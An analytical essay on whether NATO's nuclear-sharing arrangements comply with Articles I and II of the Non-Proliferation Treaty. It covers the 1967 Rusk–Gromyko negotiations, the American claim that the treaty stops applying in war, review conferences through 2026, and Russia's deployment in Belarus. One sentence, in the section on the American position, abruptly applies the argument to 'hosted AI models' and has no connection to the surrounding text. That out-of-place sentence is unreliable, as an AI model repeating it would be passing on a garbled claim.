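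The American record of 24 September gives further reasons for caution. Rusk asked whether the three Polaris submarines the United States had assigned to NATO would break the treaty. Gromyko said that he did not know and that it was too early to discuss existing arrangements. In October he confirmed that the text should not ban consultation, but reserved the right to return to the subject.

The two governments' records differ on the question of war. Rusk said that the talks concerned peacetime only, and that once war came "all bets were off". Alberque treats this as agreed. In the State Department's record, Gromyko answered that these were political considerations and that the subject was the weapons themselves. Rusk later listed war among the questions they had "usefully excluded", and the record shows no objection. In the shorter Soviet account, the two men set aside only political relations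 between allies. Gromyko may well have accepted Rusk's point, but this exchange is a weak basis for a wartime exception that the treaty never mentions.

Alberque and Selezneva also differ on how the Soviets responded when the United States gave them its written interpretation in April 1967. Alberque says they took it without comment. Selezneva, relying on a history by Roland Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, says the Soviets replied firmly that one-sided interpretations would not bind them.

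The documents support a middle position, closer to Selezneva's. Moscow knew what NATO intended to keep and chose not to make the treaty depend on it, but did not endorse it. Even a full endorsement would not have settled the legal question because, as Hood explains, an understanding between two negotiating states is evidence of a treaty's meaning only if the other negotiators knew of it and shared it.

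### How two meanings produced one text

Alberque writes that the Americans negotiated over every word to remove ambiguity. Hood concludes that they made the text ambiguous on purpose, hoping it would calm Moscow and still accommodate NATO. Both accounts are partly right. The negotiators worked hard to be clear about the fleet, but on other matters Rusk urged Gromyko to accept simple language and not to provide for every future contingency.

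The wording worked because it met the main Soviet demand under either meaning of its terms. If "transfer" means handing over possession or control, a jointly owned nuclear fleet is illegal because NATO as a body would receive the warheads. If it means moving a weapon to another place or person, the fleet is still illegal, and so is keeping American bombs in an Italian vault. Similarly, if "control" means the power to fire, neither West Germany nor a NATO committee may have it. If it includes any directing influence, allied planning is forbidden as well.

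The Soviet Union could sign knowing that the treaty ruled out both a West German bomb and the jointly owned fleet, while the United States could tell its allies that the narrower meanings were correct. The choice of meaning affected only stationing, training, planning and the wartime handover, which Washington would not give up and Moscow had decided to accept. Gromyko had warned against a text that each side would read in its own way, but by the end, insisting on a single reading would probably have prevented a treaty.

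The other members of the committee received the text on 24 August 1967, with the article on inspections still blank. Czechoslovakia's delegate praised the first two articles for leaving "no loop-holes" through which nuclear weapons could spread. India's delegate complained that they did not address stationing nuclear weapons in other countries or training those countries' forces to use them.

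## The American position that nothing is transferred until war

On 28 April 1967, four months before the committee in Geneva received the agreed text of Articles I and II, the United States told Moscow how it would interpret them. It handed over a short list of questions from its NATO allies, with the American answers. The Americans wrote that the treaty does not deal with bombs stored on allied soil, because such arrangements transfer neither weapons nor control "unless and until a decision were made to go to war". After such a decision, "the treaty would no longer be controlling". They wrote that the treaty also does not deal with nuclear planning among allies, "so long as no transfer of nuclear weapons or control over them results".

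### Deployment, consultation and war

These answers contain three separate claims, and each permits something different.

Under the deployment claim, storing a bomb in an allied country transfers nothing as long as the United States owns and controls the bomb. The claim permits the vaults at all six bases. It sets no limit on the number of bombs or countries, so American bombs in Poland would be as lawful as those in Belgium. It would also allow the United States to replace old bombs with new ones, as happened with the B61-12. Colangelo quotes an American telegram from January 1967, according to which the Soviets accepted that nothing in the treaty dealt with "exchanges of new weapons for old within existing arrangements".

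The consultation claim permits the Nuclear Planning Group and its part in approving missions, provided that no control is transferred. This condition is circular because the dispute is about whether a say in planning amounts to control.

Under the wartime claim, American troops may hand an unlocked bomb to an allied crew. Without it, the Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian aircraft would have no lawful nuclear role, although American crews could still fly from Aviano. The wartime claim needs a different kind of support from the deployment and consultation claims, because they depend on the meaning of "transfer" and "control", while it holds that the treaty no longer applies at all.

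The words "unless and until" also imply that a transfer takes place once the allies go to war. If an allied pilot merely carried an American bomb under American control, the United States would not need an exception for war. Hayashi (2021), in *NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements Revisited*, defends the legality of stationing but accepts that control passes, at least in part, when the ally's aircraft takes off. To call this sole American control, Hayashi writes, would do "an atrocious injustice to the ordinary meaning" of the word. Nassauer (2000), in *Nuclear Weapons, NATO, and the EU*, quotes a secret 1964 memorandum in which a member of the National Security Council wrote that non-nuclear allies in effect "become nuclear powers in times of war".

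Only the deployment and consultation claims could carry over directly to hosted AI models, which foreign users already use in peacetime.

### Who knew, and when

| Date | Who had the American interpretation |
|---|---|
| February to May 1967 | NATO allies, as they discussed the draft treaty |
| 28 April 1967 | The Soviet government |
| Before July 1968 | "Key delegations" in Geneva, according to NATO |
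| 1 July 1968 | Still not public when the treaty opened and 56 states signed it |
| 9 July 1968 | The US Senate and the public |
| By February 1969 | All members of the United Nations, according to testimony to the Senate |

The allies helped to write the interpretation. NATO's *Negotiations of Articles I and II the NPT*, a collection of declassified documents, includes papers from seven meetings of the alliance's Council between February and May 1967. An American paper of 25 March, now in the National Security Archive, suggested a reply for officials who were asked how the allies could be sure that Moscow would not interpret the treaty differently. The reply began "We can never be sure". It then said that the Soviets understood the American interpretations but would not publicly approve NATO's arrangements, and that an alliance united behind the interpretations could withstand Soviet propaganda.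 Some allies still wanted reassurance a year later, and a background paper for NATO's 1968 ministerial meeting in Reykjavik, summarised by Nonpro Archive (2023), addressed their questions about whether the treaty was compatible with the alliance's arrangements.

Less is known about the "key delegations". Nassauer wrote in 2000 that their identity was still a mystery, and Hood found no sign in the Geneva committee's records that its members ever discussed the American interpretation. Sweden sat on that committee, and in 1999 a Swedish diplomat said that his country had signed the treaty in 1968 without knowing the American position. He also said that letting non-nuclear states use nuclear weapons in war went against Sweden's reasons for signing. This is one person's account, given three decades later, but it suggests that the United States left even some active negotiators uninformed.

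The public learned of the interpretation eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when the Johnson administration sent it to the Senate. The delay was deliberate. In a letter of April 1968, Nicholas Katzenbach, the second-ranking official in the State Department, wrote that a public discussion before the treaty reached the Senate would not be in the interest of the United States or its allies. Nassauer also cites declassified instructions to American officials travelling abroad not to explain too much, since detailed knowledge would make it easier for other countries to object.

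A government that wants its interpretation to count against other parties can attach a formal declaration to its signature and deposit it with the treaty, but the United States did not. Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, had warned that if the wartime exception was to stay implicit, the Americans should make it perfectly clear in Geneva, "lest we later be accused of having negotiated a treaty under false pretenses".

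Hayashi thinks the late disclosure matters little. The superpowers had long quarrelled in public over NATO's arrangements, and the non-aligned states mostly left the great powers to settle the matter. Alberque adds that officials had discussed the arrangements at the United Nations, and that the *New York Times* ran an article titled "We Are Already Sharing the Bomb" in November 1965. A signatory that disliked what it learned in July 1968 could have refused to ratify the treaty or, if it had already ratified, might have tried to plead error under the law of treaties. According to Hayashi, no state did either.

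That is a good answer on deployment, because anyone who followed the news knew that American bombs were in Europe. It is a weaker answer on war, because a newspaper reader could learn that allied pilots might drop American bombs, but not that the United States would regard a future treaty as having no force once they did. Still, Sweden could have declined to ratify after the American statement was published, and that does count against it.

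### Whether Moscow's silence was consent

Lawyers call acceptance by silence acquiescence, and a state that has acquiesced may lose the right to object later. The Soviet Union is the state most likely to have acquiesced, because it had the American text for more than a year before it signed the treaty.

In his letter to Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford on 10 April 1968, Katzenbach reported that Articles I and II did not explicitly approve NATO's deployments because Moscow "was not prepared to provide such an endorsement". The Americans had warned the Soviets that "a very serious problem would arise" if Moscow officially opposed the American interpretations. Katzenbach had seen no sign that the Soviets would contradict these interpretations in public. But he wrote that this did not mean they would agree, and that the Soviet Union "could not be expected to be bound by unilateral interpretations".

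The letter shows that Washington gave Moscow the text, told it that an objection would have consequences, and received no objection. Moscow signed the treaty in those circumstances, which weakens the complaints Russia began to make decades later, in 2014. But the letter also helps Russia's case, because the official responsible for defending the arrangement to the Pentagon doubted that Moscow was bound by its silence.

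Colangelo argues that the Soviet Union accepted the American view. Under Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention, a word in a treaty has a special meaning if "the parties so intended". Colangelo thinks the two main negotiators gave "transfer" and "control" a meaning that excludes nuclear sharing. The evidence includes the telegram of January 1967, according to which the Soviets were not "enthusiastic" about some American interpretations but agreed that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. But the telegram is an American account and predates the written text by three months. Colangelo also mistakes Katzenbach for a Soviet official, which makes an American's doubts look like a Soviet acknowledgement.

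An American analysis in the National Security Archive describes commentaries in *Pravda* and *Izvestiya*, and a Moscow broadcast of 9 April, that attacked American interpretations of Article I while the treaty was still under negotiation. They objected to the idea that a united Europe could inherit British or French nuclear weapons. These attacks weaken any claim that Moscow accepted all the American interpretations. But they also show that it could object publicly when it cared enough, which makes its reticence about deployment and war more significant.

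The Soviet reply of 1967, which Selezneva reports and Alberque does not, is evidence against Soviet consent. Nassauer also describes a declassified American document according to which the Soviets did not object because they knew too little about how nuclear sharing worked. A state's silence counts as acceptance only if the state understands what it is accepting. The Soviet leaders certainly knew that the bombs were in Europe, but they may have known much less about the procedure for handing them over.

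The evidence for Soviet acquiescence is therefore fairly good on deployment and weaker on war. Even if acquiescence were proven on both, it would bind only Moscow, because Article 31(4) depends on what all the parties intended. Hood discusses a partial exception, the *Oil Platforms* case of 1996, in which the International Court of Justice used documents sent to the US Senate to interpret a treaty. But that treaty had only two parties, Iran and the United States, and both had relied on the documents in court.

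The United States would have to rely on the other parties' silence to bind them to its position. Its best evidence is the Senate testimony of February 1969, more than a year before the treaty entered into force. By then every member of the United Nations had supposedly received the questions and answers, and none had objected. But a circulated explanation of one country's views probably did not require a reply, especially when it concerned a war that had not happened.

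### The case against a wartime exception

The treaty mentions war only in its preamble, which refers to the need to avert a nuclear war and does not suggest that one would end the treaty. Hood infers from this silence that the treaty continues to apply in war. The inference is sound, because a treaty normally binds its parties until they have a legal ground to stop observing it. The negotiating history is weaker evidence than Hood suggests. Hood writes that the drafters agreed that Articles I and II would continue to apply in war, but also reports that the Geneva committee never discussed wartime transfers after receiving the final text. Rusk and Gromyko had left the subject aside.

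Article X is stronger evidence, because it provides for the kind of emergency that the Americans had in mind. A withdrawing party must give three months' notice to the UN Security Council and all other parties, and explain which "extraordinary events" led it to leave. Under the wartime claim, a government could escape the treaty's duties at once, without telling anyone or giving a reason. It is hard to see why the drafters would have written such a careful exit for emergencies if the gravest emergency made it unnecessary.

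General international law supports the same conclusion. In 2011 the International Law Commission completed draft articles on how armed conflict affects treaties. Article 3 provides that an armed conflict does not by itself end or suspend a treaty. Under Article 5, the ordinary rules of interpretation determine whether a treaty can lapse or a party can withdraw from it in a conflict. The draft articles are not binding, and they came more than forty years after the NPT. Lawyers used to put more weight on the treaties that war ended, as Hayashi explains, so the American position was less unusual in 1967 than it looks today.

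The parties came closest to addressing the question in 1985, at their third conference to review the treaty. In their Final Declaration, adopted by consensus, they called strict observance of Articles I and II central to the shared objective of "preventing under any circumstances the further proliferation of nuclear weapons". Nassauer credits a Swedish delegate with the phrase "under any circumstances". Hood regards it as a later agreement between the parties that the two articles apply in war as well as in peace.

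A defender of NATO can reasonably object to relying so heavily on the phrase "under any circumstances", since it describes an aim and does not mention war, and the United States never withdrew its interpretation. But by NATO's own count of states that possess or control nuclear weapons, a handover in war would be proliferation. It would be odd to promise to prevent proliferation under any circumstances while planning to transfer weapons in war. Peru had also raised the possibility of wartime transfers at the same conference, so the delegates had reason to think about war. The declaration supports Hood's view, although it would be weak evidence on its own.

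Critics also worry that other states could use the American argument. *Two Legal Issues*, a paper that opposes nuclear sharing, calls the argument "extremely dangerous" because it undermines the NPT and international law in general. If a decision to go to war ended the United States' obligations under Article I, it would presumably also end the Article II obligations of a non-nuclear state at war with its neighbour. That state could then accept a bomb from a friendly nuclear power, or start building one, without withdrawing from the treaty.

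### General war and self-defence

When senators asked American officials in 1968 what kind of war they meant, the officials said "general war". The treaty would stay in force during a war between two minor powers, but not during a conflict between East and West. This limit makes the exception harder to abuse, but it is missing from the text that Moscow received. That text refers only to "a decision" to go to war and does not specify who would have to make it. Nassauer points out that NATO had no definition of general war, and that because its policy allowed it to use nuclear weapons first, the alliance could decide for itself when the treaty stopped applying.

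The exception covered only general war because of the treaty's purpose. According to Nassauer, Adrian Fisher, a senior American arms control official, proposed that the preamble refer to preventing war. The United States could then argue that once a general war had begun, the treaty had failed in its purpose and no longer bound anyone. The final preamble refers to the devastation of a nuclear war and the need to avert the danger of "such a war".

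This argument has some force after a large nuclear exchange, when a rule against spreading nuclear weapons might have little left to protect. It is weak at the moment NATO would need it, because American troops would hand over the bomb before the allied pilot dropped it, and perhaps before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Until someone had used one, averting nuclear war would be as important as ever. According to the preamble, proliferation increases the danger of nuclear war, which is also a reason to keep the ban in force during a conventional war.

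Hayashi offers a better defence. War does not automatically end treaties, but legal writers have tended to treat arms control agreements, including the NPT, as more vulnerable to it than most others. On this view, Article X helps the American side because it shows that the drafters accepted that a grave threat could release a state from its promises. The writers Hayashi cites do not discuss whether a state would still have to wait three months, which is where the wartime claim is weakest.

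Article 14 of the International Law Commission's draft articles, which Hood does not discuss, also allows a state exercising its right of self-defence to suspend the operation of a treaty "insofar as that operation is incompatible with the exercise of that right". NATO is a defensive alliance, so its members would probably claim self-defence in any war they fought. Hayashi concludes that, at least in a general war involving nuclear powers, the NPT could legally be "no longer controlling".

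That conclusion is plausible, but it is narrower than the American claim of 1967. Article 14 lets a state suspend a treaty, whereas the Americans said the treaty would lose its force once there was a decision to go to war. The United States would also have to show that the ban on transfer was incompatible with defending its allies. This would be difficult as long as American crews could drop the same bombs or American submarines could reach the same targets. It would be easier if an attack had destroyed the American aircraft and left only Belgian or Dutch ones able to fly. The same limit applies to the ally, which would need its own grounds for suspending Article II.

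Mohamed Shaker, who wrote a three-volume history of the treaty, concluded that releasing weapons to allies after a decision to go to war would violate Article I, and Hood agrees. They are right to reject the claim as the United States wrote it, because neither the treaty's purpose nor the right of self-defence supports an exception for every war. But Hood goes slightly too far in ruling out all wartime transfers, since a state might be able to justify one as self-defence in an extreme case.

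### A limited war, day by day

A hypothetical war shows how much depends on the choice between these views. On day one, Russian troops seize a strip of Lithuania, and the NATO governments decide to fight. The war stays local and nobody uses a nuclear weapon. On day three, the American president authorises the release of a bomb at Kleine Brogel. American guards unlock it, and a Belgian pilot takes off with it but returns without dropping it. On day ninety, with a ceasefire holding, the Belgian squadron still has the bomb.

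| View of the treaty | Day one | Day three | Day ninety |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stops applying after any decision to go to war (the wording of 1967) | It no longer applies | The handover is lawful | Unclear, because the wording does not provide for the treaty's return |
| It stops applying only in general war (the explanation to the Senate) | It no longer applies if this conflict counts as general war | Lawful if it counts, otherwise a breach | Unclear if it counted, otherwise still a breach |
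| States may suspend it as far as self-defence requires (Hayashi's narrower defence) | It applies, but the United States and Belgium may have grounds to suspend part of it | Lawful only if the ban prevented an effective defence | The grounds have probably gone, so Belgium must return the bomb |
| It applies until a state withdraws (Hood) | It applies | The United States breaches Article I and Belgium breaches Article II | Still a breach, unless both states gave notice on day one and the three months have passed |

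On day one nothing has changed hands, so no government has broken the treaty under any of these views. The disagreement starts to matter on day three. The Senate explanation is particularly hard to apply then. Officials used "general war" to mean an East–West conflict, which fighting between NATO and Russia is, but this war is small and conventional. The governments making the decision would also decide whether to call it general war.

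The American position has a serious gap because it includes no rule for day ninety. If the treaty applies again from the ceasefire, Belgium is immediately in breach for keeping a bomb it received lawfully. If the treaty does not apply again, a three-day crisis could leave Belgium with a nuclear weapon indefinitely. The United States could avoid the problem by taking the bomb back before the fighting ended, but the 1967 text does not require it to do so.

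Notice of withdrawal under Article X, given on day one, would take effect only around day ninety, so it would not excuse the handover on day three. Both countries would have to leave, because if only Belgium did, the United States would still be barred from transferring a bomb to "any recipient whatsoever". Leaving would end Belgium's promise not to build a bomb along with its duty not to receive one.

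The treaty would not make NATO wait to use nuclear weapons, because it does not prevent an American crew from dropping an American bomb on the first day of a war. On Hood's view, NATO would lose the use of allied pilots, who fly the aircraft at four of the six bases. A defender of the American position could still object that no alliance can wait three months for those pilots while an enemy advances.

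## Objections since 1975 and Russian weapons in Belarus

The wording of Articles I and II left nuclear sharing open to dispute, but the parties' later practice could have settled the question. They have met eleven times to review the treaty, about once every five years. According to Hood, later conduct establishes an interpretation only if it is "concordant, common and consistent", a phrase from a 1996 trade ruling. A text that a review conference adopts can also count, but only as far as the parties agreed in substance on what the treaty means.

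### What the parties agreed

The parties agreed on a text about the two articles at only four of the eleven conferences, and the later texts committed them to less than the first did.

| Conference | Agreed text on Articles I and II |
|---|---|
| 1975 | All parties have "faithfully observed" their obligations |
| 1980 | None |
| 1985 | The conference "acknowledged" the parties' own declarations that they had complied |
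| 1990, 1995 | None |
| 2000 | The parties reaffirm their commitments |
| 2005 | None |
| 2010 | The parties reaffirm their commitments |
| 2015, 2022, 2026 | None |

The 1975 statement is the best evidence in NATO's favour. The parties agreed that everyone had complied, even though the United States and the Soviet Union were both openly keeping nuclear weapons in allied countries. According to the United States, every member of the United Nations had also had access to the American interpretation for six years.

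Hood is wary of the statement because Yugoslavia complained that the conference "had failed to reach consensus on any substantive issues" and said it would have voted against the document. This is weaker evidence than Hood suggests, because Yugoslavia let the consensus stand and objected to the document as a whole. It did ask nuclear-weapon States to remove their tactical (battlefield) weapons from foreign territory, but as a first step towards disarmament.

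The 1975 statement judges how states had behaved and does not define "transfer" or "control". It supports stationing and gives some support to training and joint planning, as far as the delegates knew about them. It cannot support a wartime handover, because no ally had ever received a bomb in a war.

The agreement did not last. At the 1980 conference, Norway proposed reaffirming that all parties had observed the articles, while Morocco said it was "difficult not to consider" the deployment of nuclear weapons in third countries as contrary to Article I. The conference ended without an agreed text.

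In 1985 the parties chose the weaker verb "acknowledged", and a government can acknowledge a declaration without believing it. But they also concluded that the treaty had achieved one of its primary objectives, which would be odd if they thought the United States had been in breach all along.

States were more divided in the 1985 debate than the text suggests. Sri Lanka argued that stationing was a transfer. Yugoslavia asked the nuclear-weapon States for a new treaty that would require them to stop deployments in non-nuclear countries and withdraw the weapons already there. NATO could cite this request in its favour, since a state that thought the NPT already banned stationing would have less need for another treaty banning it. In 1990, Venezuela accepted that the articles "did not explicitly prohibit" stationing if the owner kept jurisdiction and control.

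### From questions to accusations

Mexico pressed the allies for details at the 1995 conference. As Hayashi recounts, it described an allied pilot taking off with an American bomb and suggested that control would pass to the pilot's country at that moment. Germany, Greece, Belgium and the Netherlands replied that there was no transfer and that they did not control the weapons. Their answer covered peacetime, and apparently nobody at the conference took up the question about the pilot. Germany added that no party had ever complained that sharing was incompatible with the treaty, although Morocco and Sri Lanka had.

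Other delegations were also dissatisfied. The Philippines asked the Netherlands whether it was a nuclear-weapon or non-nuclear-weapon State, and Egypt and Tanzania found Article I unclear. The same conference extended the treaty indefinitely. A defender of NATO can say that the parties knew about the bombs when they extended it, but Mexico had still received no reply to its question.

At a preparatory meeting in 1997, South Africa warned that NATO's planned enlargement into eastern Europe would increase the number of non-nuclear states taking part in nuclear training and planning. Belarus called for a zone free of nuclear weapons in Central and Eastern Europe, according to Colangelo.

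The criticism then became more direct. In 2005 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group founded in 1961 by states outside the two Cold War blocs, said nuclear-weapon States "must refrain from nuclear sharing". By 2022 it was calling the practice "a clear violation" of both articles. China asked states in 2005 to bring home all nuclear weapons deployed abroad, and in 2015 Iran accused the states concerned of a clear violation. NATO has claimed that for several decades no party questioned its arrangements in the review process. Hayashi rightly calls this claim inaccurate.

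At the 2015 conference, Russia's delegate called NATO's nuclear-sharing missions "a blatant violation" of the two articles. In the general debate, Russia said it was unlawful to train soldiers from non-nuclear states to use nuclear weapons and to include them in nuclear planning. It did not object there to stationing nuclear weapons abroad, which the Soviet Union had also done. In 2019 Russia extended the complaint to exercises that use allied aircraft, crews and airfields.

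Russia repeated the accusation in 2022, but China did more damage to NATO's legal case at the same conference by saying that nuclear sharing "has never been universally and clearly recognized by all the parties". NATO relies on that recognition. It can still argue that the parties shared its view in 1975, but it cannot claim that they share it today, because China, Iran and the Non-Aligned Movement reject it.

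### The 2026 conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026. By then the dispute extended beyond old American deployments. In March, according to Mukhatzhanov (2026), President Emmanuel Macron had announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which France may temporarily send parts of its nuclear-capable air force to allied countries. *2026 NPT Review Conference*, an analysis from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, lists eight partners, including Poland, Germany and Sweden. The French president alone would decide whether to use the weapons.

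Speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement on 4 May, Indonesia again called sharing a clear violation and urged states to end it "in time of peace or in times of war", according to UN Transcripts' *(Main Committee II) Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2026). By including times of war, it directly rejected the American wartime claim. During the preparations for the conference, South Africa and Brazil had appealed mainly to the spirit and objectives of the treaty, which is a weaker accusation than a breach of Article I.

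The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to write a paragraph that everyone could accept. The first draft, dated 6 May, noted "ongoing discussion" about nuclear sharing and expressed "concern about the potential establishment of any new nuclear sharing arrangement". The United States and several NATO allies objected, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). They argued that their arrangements were older than the treaty and consistent with it, and that the conference as a whole did not share the concern.

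A week later the text no longer included the concern about new arrangements and noted only a discussion of "longstanding and evolving" ones. Several NATO states still objected. Some wanted the document to mention benefits of stationing weapons abroad, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*. Sethi and Samudra (2026) found that by the third revision the text did little more than acknowledge "existing and evolving" arrangements, and that the fourth revision omitted the subject.

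The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reported that the conference was the third in a row to end without adopting an outcome document. Viet never submitted the final draft for adoption. The main obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (2026) that the United States insisted on language faulting Iran and Iran refused it. The failure was not caused by nuclear sharing, which the fourth revision of the draft no longer mentioned. The American delegate said that the United States had been prepared to accept that revision.

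NATO's resistance to such a mild paragraph makes legal sense. If all the parties had agreed that they were still discussing sharing in relation to Articles I and II, critics could have cited the text as proof that no common understanding existed. But the first draft would also have helped NATO, because parties that expressed concern only about new arrangements would have come close to tolerating the old ones. Deleting the paragraph left the legal position unchanged.

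The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN, 2023) proposed that, if the states concerned did not stop sharing, the parties should vote at what was then the next conference to decide that the treaty does not allow it. A large majority against NATO would have carried political weight, but it would not have settled the interpretation, because a majority that outvotes the states concerned is not an agreement between the parties. The next conference is due in 2031.

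### Why three lawyers disagree

Hayashi, Hood and Colangelo draw different conclusions from much the same history, mainly because they start from different views of what the parties had agreed by 1968.

Hayashi believes that the negotiating states knew of NATO's peacetime arrangements and quietly accepted them, so stationing is compatible with the treaty. Critics would need a new agreement to change the meaning of the articles, and they cannot get one while NATO opposes it. But Hayashi warns that acceptance is "less solid" today and that the basis for compatibility is fragile. Repeated protests may count as supplementary evidence of what the treaty means, even if they do not amount to an agreement.

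Hood finds that the parties had no shared understanding in 1968 and would have had to create one later. According to the conference records, they did so only in 1985, when they agreed to prevent proliferation "under any circumstances". Hood therefore concludes that the articles bar a handover in war but leave stationing, training and joint planning undecided.

Colangelo argues that nuclear sharing is lawful for both the United States and Russia, based on an understanding between the two countries. Colangelo compares Russia's later position to a pendulum that swung towards objection in 2015 and began to swing back when Russia put weapons in Belarus.

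This is the least convincing argument of the three, because Moscow's consent could bind only Moscow. Colangelo also argues that Russia would break the treaty if it gave up ultimate authority over weapons in Belarus. The same rule should apply to an American bomb once a Belgian pilot has taken off with it, unless the United States is right that the treaty no longer applies once a decision has been made to go to war.

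Hood criticises Hayashi for relying on secondary accounts of the negotiations and for examining later practice only from 1995. Both criticisms are fair. But starting in 1995 weakens Hayashi's own case, because it leaves out earlier conferences, including the one in 1975, whose agreed statement is the best support for Hayashi's conclusion.

The record somewhat supports NATO's position on stationing. The practice was public, the parties said in 1975 that everyone had complied, and even some critics read the articles as permitting it. The evidence on training and planning is weaker, because governments kept the details secret and Russia's legal complaint focused on those activities. None of this amounts to the consistent common practice that the legal test requires.

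States that wanted an unmistakable ban wrote one into the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, whose parties must never allow "any stationing, installation or deployment" of nuclear weapons on their territory. Hayashi considers nuclear sharing clearly incompatible with that rule. No NATO member has joined the treaty, so it does not bind the countries that store American bombs.

### The argument from disarmament

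Hood advises opponents of sharing to stop arguing about Articles I and II and to rely on Article VI, the promise to negotiate towards disarmament. In an advisory opinion of 1996, the International Court of Justice said that states must pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" such negotiations. The court therefore read Article VI as requiring a result, but some scholars, including Daniel Joyner, think that it requires only good-faith negotiation.

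Hood argues that the two views have the same result over time. In a 1969 case about the North Sea, the court held that negotiations are not meaningful if a state "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". States that keep compromising and making progress should eventually disarm. NATO's members did not have to end nuclear sharing when they joined the treaty, but they had to make steady progress. Hood reasons that after more than half a century of progress, they would at least have started to dismantle it. On this argument, Article VI allowed nuclear sharing in 1968, but the members' delay has since made it unlawful.

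Joyner's reading is a bigger problem for this argument than Hood allows. Governments can negotiate honestly, offer compromises and still fail to agree. If the duty is only to negotiate, these governments have not broken it, and it sets no deadline for removing bombs from Belgium.

The court's reading sets no deadline either, because Article VI does not specify which weapons must go first. Hood concedes in a footnote that NATO states could take other steps first, and insists only that they must give up sharing at some point. The United States can also cite large reductions. According to Colangelo, it had fewer than 1,000 nuclear warheads abroad by 1993 and fewer than 200 by 2011. Moving a bomb from Belgium back to New Mexico would also not shrink the American stockpile.

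The argument is stronger against new arrangements. A government that owes progress towards disarmament may choose its first step, but sending nuclear weapons to another country can hardly count as one. Hood makes this point about Belarus, where Russia extended the reach of its weapons in 2023. It would apply equally to American bombs in Poland.

### The deployment in Belarus

During the Cold War, Belarus was part of the Soviet Union and had Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Its later constitution committed it to becoming neutral and free of nuclear weapons. In a referendum on 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, voters approved a new version without that commitment, according to the official result.

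On 25 June President Vladimir Putin offered to convert Belarusian Su-25 attack aircraft to carry nuclear weapons. Neither government had yet announced any plan to send warheads. Within a week the analyst Nikolai Sokov, whom Colangelo quotes, predicted that Moscow would soon say it was copying NATO policy. But when the review conference met that August, Russia was still telling the other parties that NATO's exercises with non-nuclear allies were contrary to Articles I and II.

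Putin announced on 25 March 2023 that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. Belarusian pilots and missile crews began training in April. Their certification took two weeks, while NATO certification can take months. On 16 June Putin said the first warheads had arrived, and in late December President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said the deliveries were complete.

Accounts from 2026 differ in how firmly they say that Russia has stationed nuclear weapons in Belarus. Mukhatzhanov reports only that Russia announced it had begun stationing them. Mattelaer, Vansina and Verstraete (2026), in *Outcome Pending Negotiations*, write that Russia "started to forward-deploy" them, while MP-IDSA treats the stationing as a fact. There is little public evidence about the number of warheads or how they are guarded, and much of it comes from the presidents of Russia and Belarus.

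Putin defended the plan by saying that the Americans "have been doing this for decades" and that Russia would do the same without violating its obligations. The Belarusian foreign ministry said that converting aircraft, training pilots and deploying warheads "without transferring control over them" complied with the treaty. This argument is very close to the American answer of 1967. The American position permits almost every part of the arrangement, as the following table shows.

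| American position | What it would allow Russia to do |
|---|---|
| The treaty covers bombs and warheads, but not the aircraft that carry them | Convert Belarusian Su-25s |
| The treaty permits whatever it does not prohibit, including training | Train Belarusian crews |
| Deployment is not a transfer if the owner keeps control | Store warheads in Belarus under Russian guard |
| Allies may plan together if no control passes | Give Lukashenko a say in their use |
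| The treaty stops applying after a decision to go to war | Hand a warhead to a Belarusian pilot |

In a second defence, Russia's foreign ministry argued that the Belarus arrangement is unlike NATO's because Russia and Belarus form a Union State with "a single territory and a common military doctrine". This argument is weak because Belarus is a separate party to the NPT with its own duties under Article II, and Article I forbids transfer to any recipient whatsoever. The Soviet Union itself objected to a similar argument for a united Europe in the 1960s, and a union whose members remain separate states has an even weaker claim.

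Russia can defend its deployment in Belarus by citing the Union State and still call NATO's arrangements illegal. If it cites American practice instead, it has to drop that accusation or admit that it is breaking the treaty too.

Russia's statements in 2026 suggest that it has moved away from the legal accusation without accepting NATO's arrangements. According to MP-IDSA, Russia's national report for the review conference described nuclear sharing in Europe as a threat to Russian security and to strategic stability. *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, Russia's address on non-proliferation to the conference, criticised plans for military facilities of nuclear-weapon States in Australia but did not mention nuclear sharing. Putin told the delegates that Russia strictly observes the letter and spirit of the treaty, according to News On AIR's *Russian President Vladimir Putin says Russia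 abides by NPT letter and spirit* (2026). A complaint about security, unlike one based on Article I, lets Russia oppose American bombs in Germany while keeping its own weapons in Belarus.

### Whether NATO's case is different

At the United Nations in October 2023, American diplomats argued that their country's nuclear sharing arrangements were lawful and that Russia's were a cause for concern. They said that the United States keeps custody and control of its bombs, that Russia had not raised nuclear sharing as an NPT issue until 2015, and that Lukashenko had claimed to control the weapons in Belarus.

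The first point does not distinguish the two cases, because Russia replied that the weapons in Belarus are "fully under the control of the Russian Federation". The second is a good answer to Russia's objections, because Russia waited so long to raise them, but it does not show that Russia's own deployment is unlawful. If decades of Russian silence helped make it lawful to station nuclear weapons in another state, Russia can rely on the same rule.

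Lukashenko's remarks are more relevant. He has said "These are our weapons and we will use them" and has claimed a personal veto over their use. A veto would give him roughly what NATO's allies have, so if Italy's arrangement is lawful, his veto is too. But if he could use the weapons without Russian consent, Russia would have transferred control even on the American interpretation, and Colangelo agrees that this would break the treaty. Lukashenko's boast is poor evidence that Russia has given him that power.

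Supporters of NATO also point to Russia's behaviour. Mattelaer and colleagues, whose paper NATO helped to fund, argue that Russian nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine and China's growing arsenal are the main causes of instability. That is a serious reason to fear the deployment in Belarus more than the one in Belgium, but it does not change the meaning of "transfer", because Article I makes no exception for states with defensive aims.

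The age of NATO's arrangements is a better basis for distinguishing them from Russia's in Belarus. They existed before the treaty, and Moscow knew that NATO meant to keep them. A lawyer could argue that the parties tolerated those arrangements without permitting every nuclear-weapon State to create new ones. That exception would not cover Belarus, although the treaty contains no clause protecting older practices.

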